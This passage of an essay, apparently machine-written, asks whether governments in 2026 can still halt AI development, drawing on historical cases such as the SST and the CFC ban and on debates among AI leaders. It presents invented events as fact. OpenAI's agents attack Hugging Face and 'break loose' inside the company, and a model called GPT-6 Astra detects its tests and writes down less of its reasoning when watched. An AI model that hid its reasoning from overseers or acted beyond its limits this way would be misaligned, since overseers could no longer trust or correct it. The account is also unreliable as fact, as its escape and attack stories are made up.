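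Most of these state measures concern consumer protection, transparency and incident reporting. Two bills in Congress come closer to proposing a halt. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Crowell & Moring also mention a newly elected House member, William Lawrence, who campaigned for a pause on AI development.

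Neither bill is close to becoming law. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, but a bill usually needs 60 votes to get through the Senate. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any AI law must also survive a possible veto by a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat agreed, an override would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

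### Companies that ask for rules, and a president who resists them

Some AI companies have asked for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive wants the industry to slow down, and Reuters reported on 9 September that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. These requests are evidence against the view that the whole industry opposes every restriction. They can also serve a company's interests, since one national law may be easier to comply with than many stricter state laws. When OpenAI made its request, its president was among the main donors to Leading the Future.

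Trump was less willing to regulate than some of the companies. In mid-September, according to Axios, he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and its reported terms do not limit training. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

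The accord's outside audits could give a later government some of the information it would need for a halt. But the accord lets politicians say they have acted, which makes a binding law seem less urgent.

### Whether influence of this kind is a marker

Nobody has said how much lobbying or public attachment to AI would make a halt unachievable, and the evidence from 2026 doesn't suggest steady movement towards any such level. AI companies grew much richer while public opinion turned against them. Trump dismissed guardrails in September, then announced joint ones with China in November, though without details. Because political influence can shift this much in a few months, it hasn't reached a point of no return.

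It could become one if companies gained the power to stop public opinion from shifting back. Barnett warns companies might use their own AI systems to persuade the public, and cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. If such methods worked well enough, elections would no longer correct the problem. The 2026 midterms suggest that companies were far from having that power.

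Dependence on AI is hard to undo. A hospital that has replaced its typists with AI, for example, can't quickly rehire them. Each year of adoption would therefore make it harder to impose a halt that restricted inference.

The more immediate danger from company influence is delay. As NDTV Profit explains, a determined opponent can stop or dilute a bill more easily than its supporters can pass it. Companies don't have to win over the public if they can keep the support of 41 senators or the president. A treaty for an international halt would be even harder to approve, since it needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting.

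US voters can replace the president in November 2028, but the winner takes office in January 2029. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher able to advance deep learning by March 2028. If it meets that target, it will have had the system for about ten months when the new presidential term begins.

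## Civilian technologies that were stopped after being called unstoppable

Most of the proposed markers depend on a belief about how governments behave once a technology has foreign rivals, rich owners or millions of users. Governments have sometimes stopped technologies under those conditions. If a government has stopped even one technology after the kind of event a marker describes, then that event doesn't always make a halt impossible. This doesn't show that a government could do the same with AI.

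The table lists four stops and one plant that opened even though its original purpose had largely disappeared.

| Technology | Why stopping looked hard | Spent by then | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US supersonic airliner | Two rivals were ahead | About $860 million | Congress, 1971 | No American supersonic airliner has entered service |
| Zwentendorf nuclear plant, Austria | The plant was finished | Several billion schillings | Voters, 1978 | The plant never opened |
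| Superconducting Super Collider, Texas | Construction was well under way | About $2 billion | Congress, 1993 | Nobody has built a collider as powerful |
| Chlorofluorocarbons | A profitable industry supplied the whole world | An established industry | Governments, from 1987 | Legal production almost ended |
| THORP reprocessing plant, Britain | The plant was finished and had foreign customers | About £1.8 billion | The British government, 1993 | The plant ran from 1994 to 2018 |

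### The American supersonic airliner

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States government to building a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that flies faster than sound. According to *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's book *Advice and Dissent* (1974), the aircraft industry, the federal aviation agencies and the Air Force saw it as the "next inevitable advance" in commercial aviation. They also feared that the Soviet Union, or Britain and France with their joint Concorde, would take the market. Officials seemed to realise that the aircraft was premature, but thought international competition left them no choice.

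Kennedy named three problems that might justify ending the programme: technical difficulties, poor economics, and sonic booms that the public wouldn't accept. All three arose. The planned weight grew from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds, and the expected boom grew with it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had already tested weaker booms on Oklahoma City in 1964, eight times a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and only 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the noise.

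President Nixon ordered two reviews of the American supersonic airliner programme in 1969. One concluded that foreign competition wasn't materialising, because Concorde's prospects were very doubtful. The other, led by the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended ending the contracts. Nixon went ahead, saying he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport. The argument about foreign competition prevailed inside the administration even though the government's own advisers had found it weak.

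The opposition began outside government. William Shurcliff, who had worked in the administration of a physics laboratory, co-founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in March 1967 and ran it in his spare time. It grew to about 4,000 members. In 1967 the airliner's critics won only 19 votes in the Senate. The airliner's main supporters there, Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, represented Boeing's home state and chaired committees that controlled billions of dollars. In December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 against the funding. An aide to Magnuson later explained that trading votes and pressuring colleagues stops working once an issue has the whole country's attention.

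Historians differ on what changed Congress's mind. In *The Great Boomdoggle*, Suisman mainly credits the sonic boom. Primack and von Hippel agree that environmental harm drew attention to the project, but think Congress withdrew its support mainly because the budget was tight and the aircraft looked like a poor use of money. Supporters had also promised jobs, and the Transportation Department sent members of Congress a map of the contracts each state could expect. The economist George Eads responded with a map for the opposition, which showed that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they received.

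Congress narrowly voted against the airliner in March 1971, by 215 to 204 in the House and 51 to 46 in the Senate, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST*. The administration tried to revive it in May, but the Senate refused by 58 to 37 and then voted 92 to 3 to compensate the manufacturers and airlines, as The Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971) reported. The contracts required the government to refund the contractors' share of the costs if it cancelled, according to a decision by GAO, the auditing agency of Congress. *Supersonic flight*, an article from March 1971, put spending so far at $860 million and the total after settlement at about $1.1 billion, so cancelling added more than a quarter to the project's cost.

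Prototypes of Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 had been flying for about two years by then, so the United States was behind when it gave up. It lost very little by stopping. Invention & Technology's *The Other Ssts* reports that the rival programs needed massive subsidies and built only 20 Concordes and 17 Tu-144s. Britain had considered dropping Concorde in 1964, but its treaty with France had no exit clause and ministers feared that France would sue.

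The case of supersonic airliners weakens the claim that a country can't stop while its rivals continue. It also shows that people can badly overestimate what a rival will gain. But Congress might have voted differently if people had expected the airliners to bring military dominance, as many expect of advanced AI.

### A finished power plant and a half-dug tunnel

Austria planned three nuclear power plants and built the first at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant* quotes a television advertisement in which the plant's owner promised "efficiency and independence". The advertisement presented nuclear power as desirable rather than inevitable, but having a finished plant was a strong argument for opening it, because most of the money had been spent and the benefits were still to come.

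On 5 November 1978, 50.47% voted against starting the plant, and parliament banned nuclear power that December. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, supported the plant and had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than against nuclear power. He stayed in office and his party won the next election.

The ban was less secure at first than it looks now. The owners kept the plant in working order for more than six years, until they agreed in March 1985 to liquidate the company, according to *after the referendum*. A new vote during that time could have overturned the ban. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 then ended the debate. The unused plant cost 14 billion schillings (about €1 billion) in total, including maintenance and liquidation, or roughly 1% to 2% of Austria's yearly GDP at the time.

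The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator that the United States was building near Dallas, in a ring-shaped tunnel planned to be 87 kilometres long. The estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $11 billion in 1993. By then the government had spent about $2 billion and workers had dug about 23 kilometres of tunnel. President Clinton asked Congress to continue the project, warning that abandoning it would damage American leadership in basic science. The House voted 282 to 143 against the project in October 1993, and Congress provided $640 million to shut it down.

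Clinton's warning came true, unlike the warnings about the SST. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discovered the Higgs boson in 2012 with a less powerful accelerator it had built. Congress was willing to give up first place in a race that mattered to the scientists involved. But the prize was knowledge and prestige, and American physicists shared in both by working at CERN.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

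Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a closer test of the markers on revenue and widespread use. Companies in many countries sold them for refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and by the mid-1980s the world was making about a million tonnes a year. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Producers disputed the evidence and argued that nothing could replace CFCs in many uses.

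Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production and consumption of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They agreed before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. Later amendments required rich countries to phase out CFCs by 1996 and all other countries to do so by 2010.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, reversed its position within three weeks. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was already thinning, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. A company can therefore give up a profitable product quickly, but CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and it expected to sell the replacements. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, earn nearly all of their revenue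 from frontier models.

The Montreal Protocol gave countries reasons to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the switch away from CFCs. If Norland, the fictional country that refuses to join an AI halt, had stayed out of the protocol, it would have struggled to buy CFCs from members or sell CFCs to them. An AI halt could similarly use access to chips to encourage countries to join.

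The Montreal Protocol restricted the production of CFCs but let people keep their old refrigerators. An AI halt that leaves existing models running is easier for the public to accept for the same reason. But unlike an old refrigerator, which can't be used to make more CFCs, a released model can be copied and trained further.

The phase-out has largely lasted, although some producers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of the main CFCs had been rising since 2012, and a year later others traced much of the rise to eastern China. Chinese authorities then cracked down, and emissions fell. Monitoring stations could detect the violation because the gas mixes into the atmosphere, but training an AI model in secret releases nothing comparable.

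### THORP and entrapment

The British government, by contrast, let the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) open even though the original case for it had weakened. State-owned British Nuclear Fuels built the plant at Sellafield, in north-west England, to separate plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. Parliament approved the project in 1978, when planners expected a new type of reactor to need the plutonium. By the time the plant was ready in the early 1990s, Britain had given up on building those reactors and uranium was cheap.

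William Walker analysed the decision in *Entrapment in large technology systems* (2000). An institution is entrapped when its commitments prevent it from abandoning a project, even after the reasons for the project have weakened. On Walker's account, the money already spent was part of the problem, but Japanese and German utilities had also signed contracts and helped to pay for the plant, so cancelling it would have caused legal and diplomatic trouble. The company's future and its managers' reputations also depended on the plant. Each commitment made the next easier to justify, and the people best placed to question the project had the most to lose if it was cancelled.

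Sunk capital can't explain why Britain's THORP opened and Austria's Zwentendorf did not, since both were finished when the decision came. Austria let its voters decide and owed little to outsiders, while the British government made the decision itself and had to consider foreign customers. The American SST also had expensive contracts, but they specified the cost of cancellation, so Congress could pay it and end the program.

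AI companies are making the kind of commitments Walker described, such as Anthropic's long-term contracts for computing power. Suppliers borrow and build based on these commitments. A halt would be easier to impose if the contracts set a price for cancellation, or if governments had agreed in advance who would bear the loss.

THORP closed in 2018, after completing most of its contracts. Entrapment had delayed the closure by about 25 years, but it still benefited people who feared that each year of operation added to the waste and the plutonium stockpile. With AI, however, a delay of even a few years could defeat the purpose of a halt, if companies used that time to build a dangerous model they could not control.

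### Stops that governments later reconsidered

The United States also banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, under an FAA rule that took effect in 1973 and kept Concorde to ocean routes. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to repeal the ban and set a noise limit instead. By then, engineers were testing aircraft designed to fly faster than sound without a loud boom on the ground. The ban had lasted half a century, but it was meant to prevent a specific harm, and people began to question it once they thought they could avoid that harm without it.

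The original stop lasted partly because supersonic airliners remained an unattractive product, so for most of those years nobody had much reason to challenge it. NASA and the aircraft industry began work on another one in 1990 but gave up because Boeing saw no ready market and NASA had to cut its spending, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). A halt on AI would have to withstand a constant temptation to resume, since better models would be worth a great deal to anyone who thought them safe.

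Scientific taboos can end even more suddenly. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes how climate scientists long avoided research on geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate to reduce global warming. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. Scientists had avoided the research only because they thought it disreputable, and one respected colleague was able to change their view.

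### Longer lists of abandoned technologies

Several researchers have collected such cases because they think people exaggerate how inevitable technology is. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts lists technologies that developed far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium linked to 500,000 deaths a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s. Countries have also barely pursued the genetic modification of humans, even though they have no explicit agreement to hold back, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces pushing them are weaker than many assume.

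Her colleagues use a narrower test. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for the three cases the group has investigated.

| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
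|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition became national, and accidents reinforced it |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards were reluctant to approve them |

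These sums are large enough to compare with AI, but much of the value would have gone to the public rather than to whoever took the risk. Pfizer wouldn't have earned trillions of dollars by finishing its vaccine trials a month or two earlier. AI Impacts calls this uncertainty over who stood to gain the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI companies, by contrast, already collect billions from their customers.

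AI Impacts also gives one reason stops can last once a regulator is in charge. People blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong but seldom for rejecting something useful, so officials lean towards refusal. An AI regulator would have a similar bias, but a government would first have to create it and give it the power to refuse approval.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, gives a longer list in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), including nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. He thinks such lists undercount restraint, because people remember the weapons states built and forget the ones they abandoned. People may also assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

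Some of his examples have simpler explanations. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to people seeing petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but batteries were also much worse than petrol at storing energy. A technology that failed because it performed badly is weak evidence about whether governments can stop one that performs well.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

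The first table includes only technologies that were stopped. If campaigners had tried to stop 200 technologies and succeeded with four, the table would list the same four. To estimate the chance of success, a researcher would need a list of all serious attempts, including the failures, and none of these authors provides one. Maas's point about forgotten cases means the examples could make success look either more or less likely than it is. They can refute a claim that a stop is impossible after a given event, but they can't show how likely a stop is.

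Nearly all of the stopped technologies had substitutes. Passengers flew on slower jets, Austria built a coal-fired power station near Zwentendorf, and chemical companies replaced CFCs. Under a halt on AI, existing models would only partly substitute for the better ones that some governments and companies are counting on.

The stopped technologies were also narrow and impossible to hide, like an airliner or an 87-kilometre tunnel. The largest AI data centres are just as visible, but AI Impacts points out that a site training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas the construction of a nuclear reactor soon becomes obvious.

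Earlier stops could also succeed without being complete. Two nuclear plants pose roughly twice the risk of one, so Austria made itself safer by not running its own, even though its neighbours kept theirs. With AI, a single sufficiently capable system might endanger everyone. AI Impacts concludes that if so, controls as successful as those on nuclear power would not be enough.

The way most of these projects were funded helped their opponents. The SST and the Super Collider needed new grants from Congress each year, so opponents had to win only once to stop them. When senators filibustered the SST's funding, the Senate set aside the whole transport budget, and Congress later passed a temporary one that restricted spending on the airliner, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's account of the 1971 budget. Private companies fund frontier AI, so its development continues unless Congress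 acts.

The cancelled American projects also involved less money than AI does. When Congress cancelled them, the SST had cost about 0.07% of one year's GDP and the Super Collider about 0.03%. Four technology companies planned capital expenditure equal to about 2.3% of GDP in 2026 alone. Zwentendorf's cost was closer to that share of GDP, but Austria paid it over more than a decade, and its stock market didn't depend on the plant.

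Time may be the most important difference between these cases and frontier AI. Congress cancelled the SST eight years after Kennedy committed to it. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol 13 years after the first scientific warning about CFCs, and took another nine to end most production in rich countries. CFCs stayed the same during those years, but better algorithms could make it possible to train a dangerous model below a fixed compute ceiling within a few years.

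Maas adds that technologies restrained in the past often took a long time to develop with nothing to sell along the way, belonged to a single institution, or were unpopular with the public. He judged in 2022 that AI had these features only weakly or not at all. The first two judgements still hold, since several companies sell each generation of models while building the next. The third is out of date, since American public opinion has turned against AI.

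### Which markers history has tested

The historical cases count most heavily against using capital already spent as a marker. Governments have abandoned finished and half-finished projects, and paid extra to do so. THORP survived, but its contracts and institutions mattered more than the cost of the building. A marker based on AI investment should therefore consider who would be owed money after a halt, as well as how much companies have spent.

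The marker of parity also looks weaker. The United States gave up supersonic airliners when it was behind, and gave up the Super Collider even though others might take the lead in physics. Neither race was about national security, so military programmes are a better comparison. By Maas's count, most states that considered nuclear weapons ended up without them. But many of those states had an ally's protection or faced pressure from a stronger state. The United States and China have no stronger state to protect or restrain them.

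Boeing's supersonic transport (SST) was cancelled despite support from the president and two powerful senators. The Montreal Protocol is further evidence that an industry's wealth may not protect its product from a ban, and it shows that a product in daily use around the world, in this case CFCs, can be phased out. However, CFCs only partly test whether self-funding and public dependence would prevent a halt on AI, because the companies that made them had other products and their customers could switch to substitutes.

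None of these technologies was a file that anyone could copy. The closest comparison is encryption software. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but in 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The government investigated him for three years without bringing charges, and in 2000 it relaxed most of its controls. This wasn't an attempted halt, because officials wanted to limit who could use encryption rather than stop its development, but it supports the view that published software is very hard to take back.

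Automated research has no precedent among these technologies. When Congress ended the SST programme, Boeing's engineers had to find other work and the design stopped improving. A halt on AI that left automated researchers running would not stop improvement in this way, because the research would continue without people.

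## Whether it is already too late: the positions in 2026

Past cases can show that a government stopped a technology under difficult conditions, but not whether governments can still stop AI development. In 2026 some people said it was already impossible to stop. Others thought governments could still stop it but had little time left. A few worried that development might never recover from a pause.

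### Amodei's case that nobody could stop it

The best-known statement that AI can't be stopped is Amodei's, although he has since asked for a slowdown. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. He argued that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and that even if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, because the technology is so valuable and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a stop.

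A simple recipe still needs a huge number of chips, and Amodei's plan relied on this. He saw room for "a slight moderation", in which democracies deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years and use the time to build AI more carefully. But if restricting the chip supply can hold China back against its will, governments could also use it to enforce a halt that China had joined. Amodei thought the controls would work for only a few years, until the autocracies made their own chips. That is a good reason to doubt that chip controls alone could sustain a halt for decades, but it is only weak evidence that a halt can't begin.

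His claim about rival companies looks weaker than it did in January. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto says he thinks two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If so, a government would have fewer companies to stop.

President Trump objects instead that the United States must not lose its lead over China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*. He has also called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*. He is arguing that a slowdown would sacrifice too much or isn't needed, and either could be true even if a slowdown is possible. Barnett's definition assumes governments that are already convinced of the danger, so under it Trump's refusal doesn't mean that the option is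 lost.

His own administration has also provided some evidence that the government can act. Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, sees the June 2026 export order, after which Anthropic disabled two models, as a precedent for pausing AI. He concedes that officials handled it badly, had bad motives and didn't really consider China. The precedent is also narrow, since the order interrupted access to finished models from one American company and didn't stop anyone from training new ones.

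### Amodei's change of position

By June, Amodei was complaining in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moved too slowly for AI. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree.

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a slowdown. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

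He also explained why a pause in 2023 had made little sense to him. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers couldn't have learned much from them about the risks of later ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are far more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

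Amodei has changed his mind more about how useful extra time would be than about how much is available. In January he already wanted democracies to use part of their lead for caution, and in September he still treated that lead as the limit on the time available. He wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting model training.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Only the first of these arguments bears on whether a pause could work, and the other two are reasons not to want one.

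Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes Amodei's "infeasible" to refer to a pause without China. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. Until Amodei answers, his statement is weak evidence about the kind of halt MIRI proposes.

Even so, Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block a model's release, its use inside the company and even its training if they judged the risks unacceptable, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A regulator with these powers could keep a company from training its next model until the company showed that it was safe.

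So Amodei now thinks that democratic governments can slow their companies down and stop particular models, as far as their lead over China allows. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. He rejects a general stop. Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, responded that governments must ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

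### A halt that is still possible, but not for long

MIRI's researchers think a halt would still work but is becoming harder to achieve, and the events of 2026 support their concern about timing. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, but that the company didn't start to disclose this properly until the end of July. MIRI's draft allows another 120 days for registering chips. Together, these delays could put about half a year between a warning sign and a working halt, even if governments needed no time to negotiate.

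Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, gives a more specific deadline in *It's still up to us in 2027*. She thinks the world could reach a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, when companies might have models that are smarter than people in every way and that nobody can control or switch off. Counted from December 2026, that is between December 2027 and June 2028, before the next American president takes office. Her forecast depends on AI soon matching the best human researchers, and METR had recently found that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. She was also urging listeners to change careers, so she had a reason to stress the urgency. But she doesn't think the situation is hopeless, and points to public support, California's reporting law and several proposals in Congress.

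The main objection to this view, set out in an October 2026 article in Mint, is that even if a pause is feasible in principle, the United States and China are unlikely to sustain one because each fears falling behind the other.

Inference-only chips are a partial answer to this. More than two dozen researchers proposed them, and two of those researchers told Nautilus that the chips would restrict operations needed for training and could be set up to run only approved models. A government that wanted to resume training would first have to make new training chips, which takes longer than changing a policy. However, governments would still have to keep track of the millions of existing chips that can train models.

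Others expect a halt only after a disaster. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the security consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed arms control negotiators about a treaty between the United States and China. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after an AI incident that kills people, perhaps by cutting power to tens of millions for a month. But he says the United States doesn't yet have the technology to confidently check that China has stopped. If so, the two leaders might agree to a pause and still be unable to trust it.

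*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes a similar point about politics. It is fairly pessimistic about restraint, but argues that political will might change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that governments have made efforts on the necessary scale before. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Scott Alexander thinks a global pause is the best plan but an unlikely one, so he wants people to prepare for a world without it, for instance by encouraging AI companies to take safety seriously.

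These people mostly agree that a halt is still possible, and disagree about how likely it is. Someone who gives it a 5% chance may sound much like someone who thinks it is too late, but they should act differently. Verification work is worth doing if a disaster might suddenly make governments willing to act, and nearly useless if no halt could work.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Many employees of AI companies want that kind of preparation. According to Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, more than 1,300 people, from every American frontier company, signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on technical and institutional tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

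The signers asked for the means to slow down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The wording was a compromise, and Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that one signer, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, called it probably close to the best possible for a text that so many people could accept. Thomas sees roughly a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse.

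The letter is good evidence that people who build frontier models take the danger seriously and would accept some restraint, but not that they would accept a halt. Their request also implies that the tools aren't ready, which fits what Jeremie Harris says about verification.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have paused

Both companies stopped parts of their work in 2026, mostly after their agents had acted outside the limits set for them.

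According to Axios, OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company then restarted the run and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. The pause hadn't settled whether the model was safe. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe.

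In late September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause, covering other training of its most capable models as well as their testing and use with tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It is unclear whether the broader pause has ended.

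Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside tests of its models' cyber skills and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. On 30 November it paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports that the delay was a precaution, not a response to an incident, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

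METR measured Anthropic's progress at twice its earlier rate, so Anthropic could lose as much progress in six weeks as it once made in three months. The actual loss is probably smaller, because only one phase of training is on hold.

A leading company can evidently stop an expensive project without going out of business, but no rival had to stop at the same time, and no outside authority could have enforced any of these pauses. The pauses whose length is known lasted weeks. Anthropic has also committed to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research, less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei suggests for a law. The commitment may be this short because waiting puts a company at a disadvantage when its competitors don't wait.

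Two developments could make voluntary pauses rarer. 80,000 Hours points out that since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have let it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A company that pauses for a month could also fall several months behind if a rival fully automates its research. Outside evaluators could at least confirm that a company had stopped, but Mowshowitz says the companies haven't given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

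### Easy to stop and hard to restart

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a LessWrong essay, worries about the opposite problem. According to wolajacy, two forces drive AI forward: rising investment and Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the market, and investors scare easily, for which wolajacy cites the recent "Jensen Huang crisis". If a pause broke the momentum, restarting would be difficult, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter". Only Moore's law would then remain. In wolajacy's view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

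If this is right, a halt is easier to achieve than most of the markers suggest. Governments would mainly need to break investors' confidence, and a secret project would struggle to raise money. MIRI's researchers, who want a halt that could last for decades, might even see a slow recovery as an advantage. It would be a bigger problem for people who want a pause of a year or two.

But the argument leaves out better algorithms, which have cut the compute needed for training every year. It also gives too little weight to the money companies would still earn from their existing models during a pause. Frightened investors also soon returned that autumn. Anthropic's record listing came three weeks after Alphabet's worst day on the stock market.

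Moore's law alone would eventually make a restart affordable. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years, it would grow 32-fold during a ten-year pause. A company could then repeat one of today's largest training runs with about 3% of today's budget. Training chips would probably improve more slowly if factories had to stop making them, but a restart would still not require 2026 levels of investment.

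Katja Grace's examples also suggest that a technology can regain lost momentum. The American ban on strep A vaccine trials eventually ended, and geoengineering research, a case her colleagues studied, grew quickly once the taboo against it broke. If people have as much choice about technology as Grace thinks, those who stopped could later decide to resume.

The American supersonic airliner never came back, but airlines had little reason to want it. Demand for better AI would probably survive a pause. Even so, a pause could last much longer than its supporters intended, because governments would have to agree that it was safe to resume.
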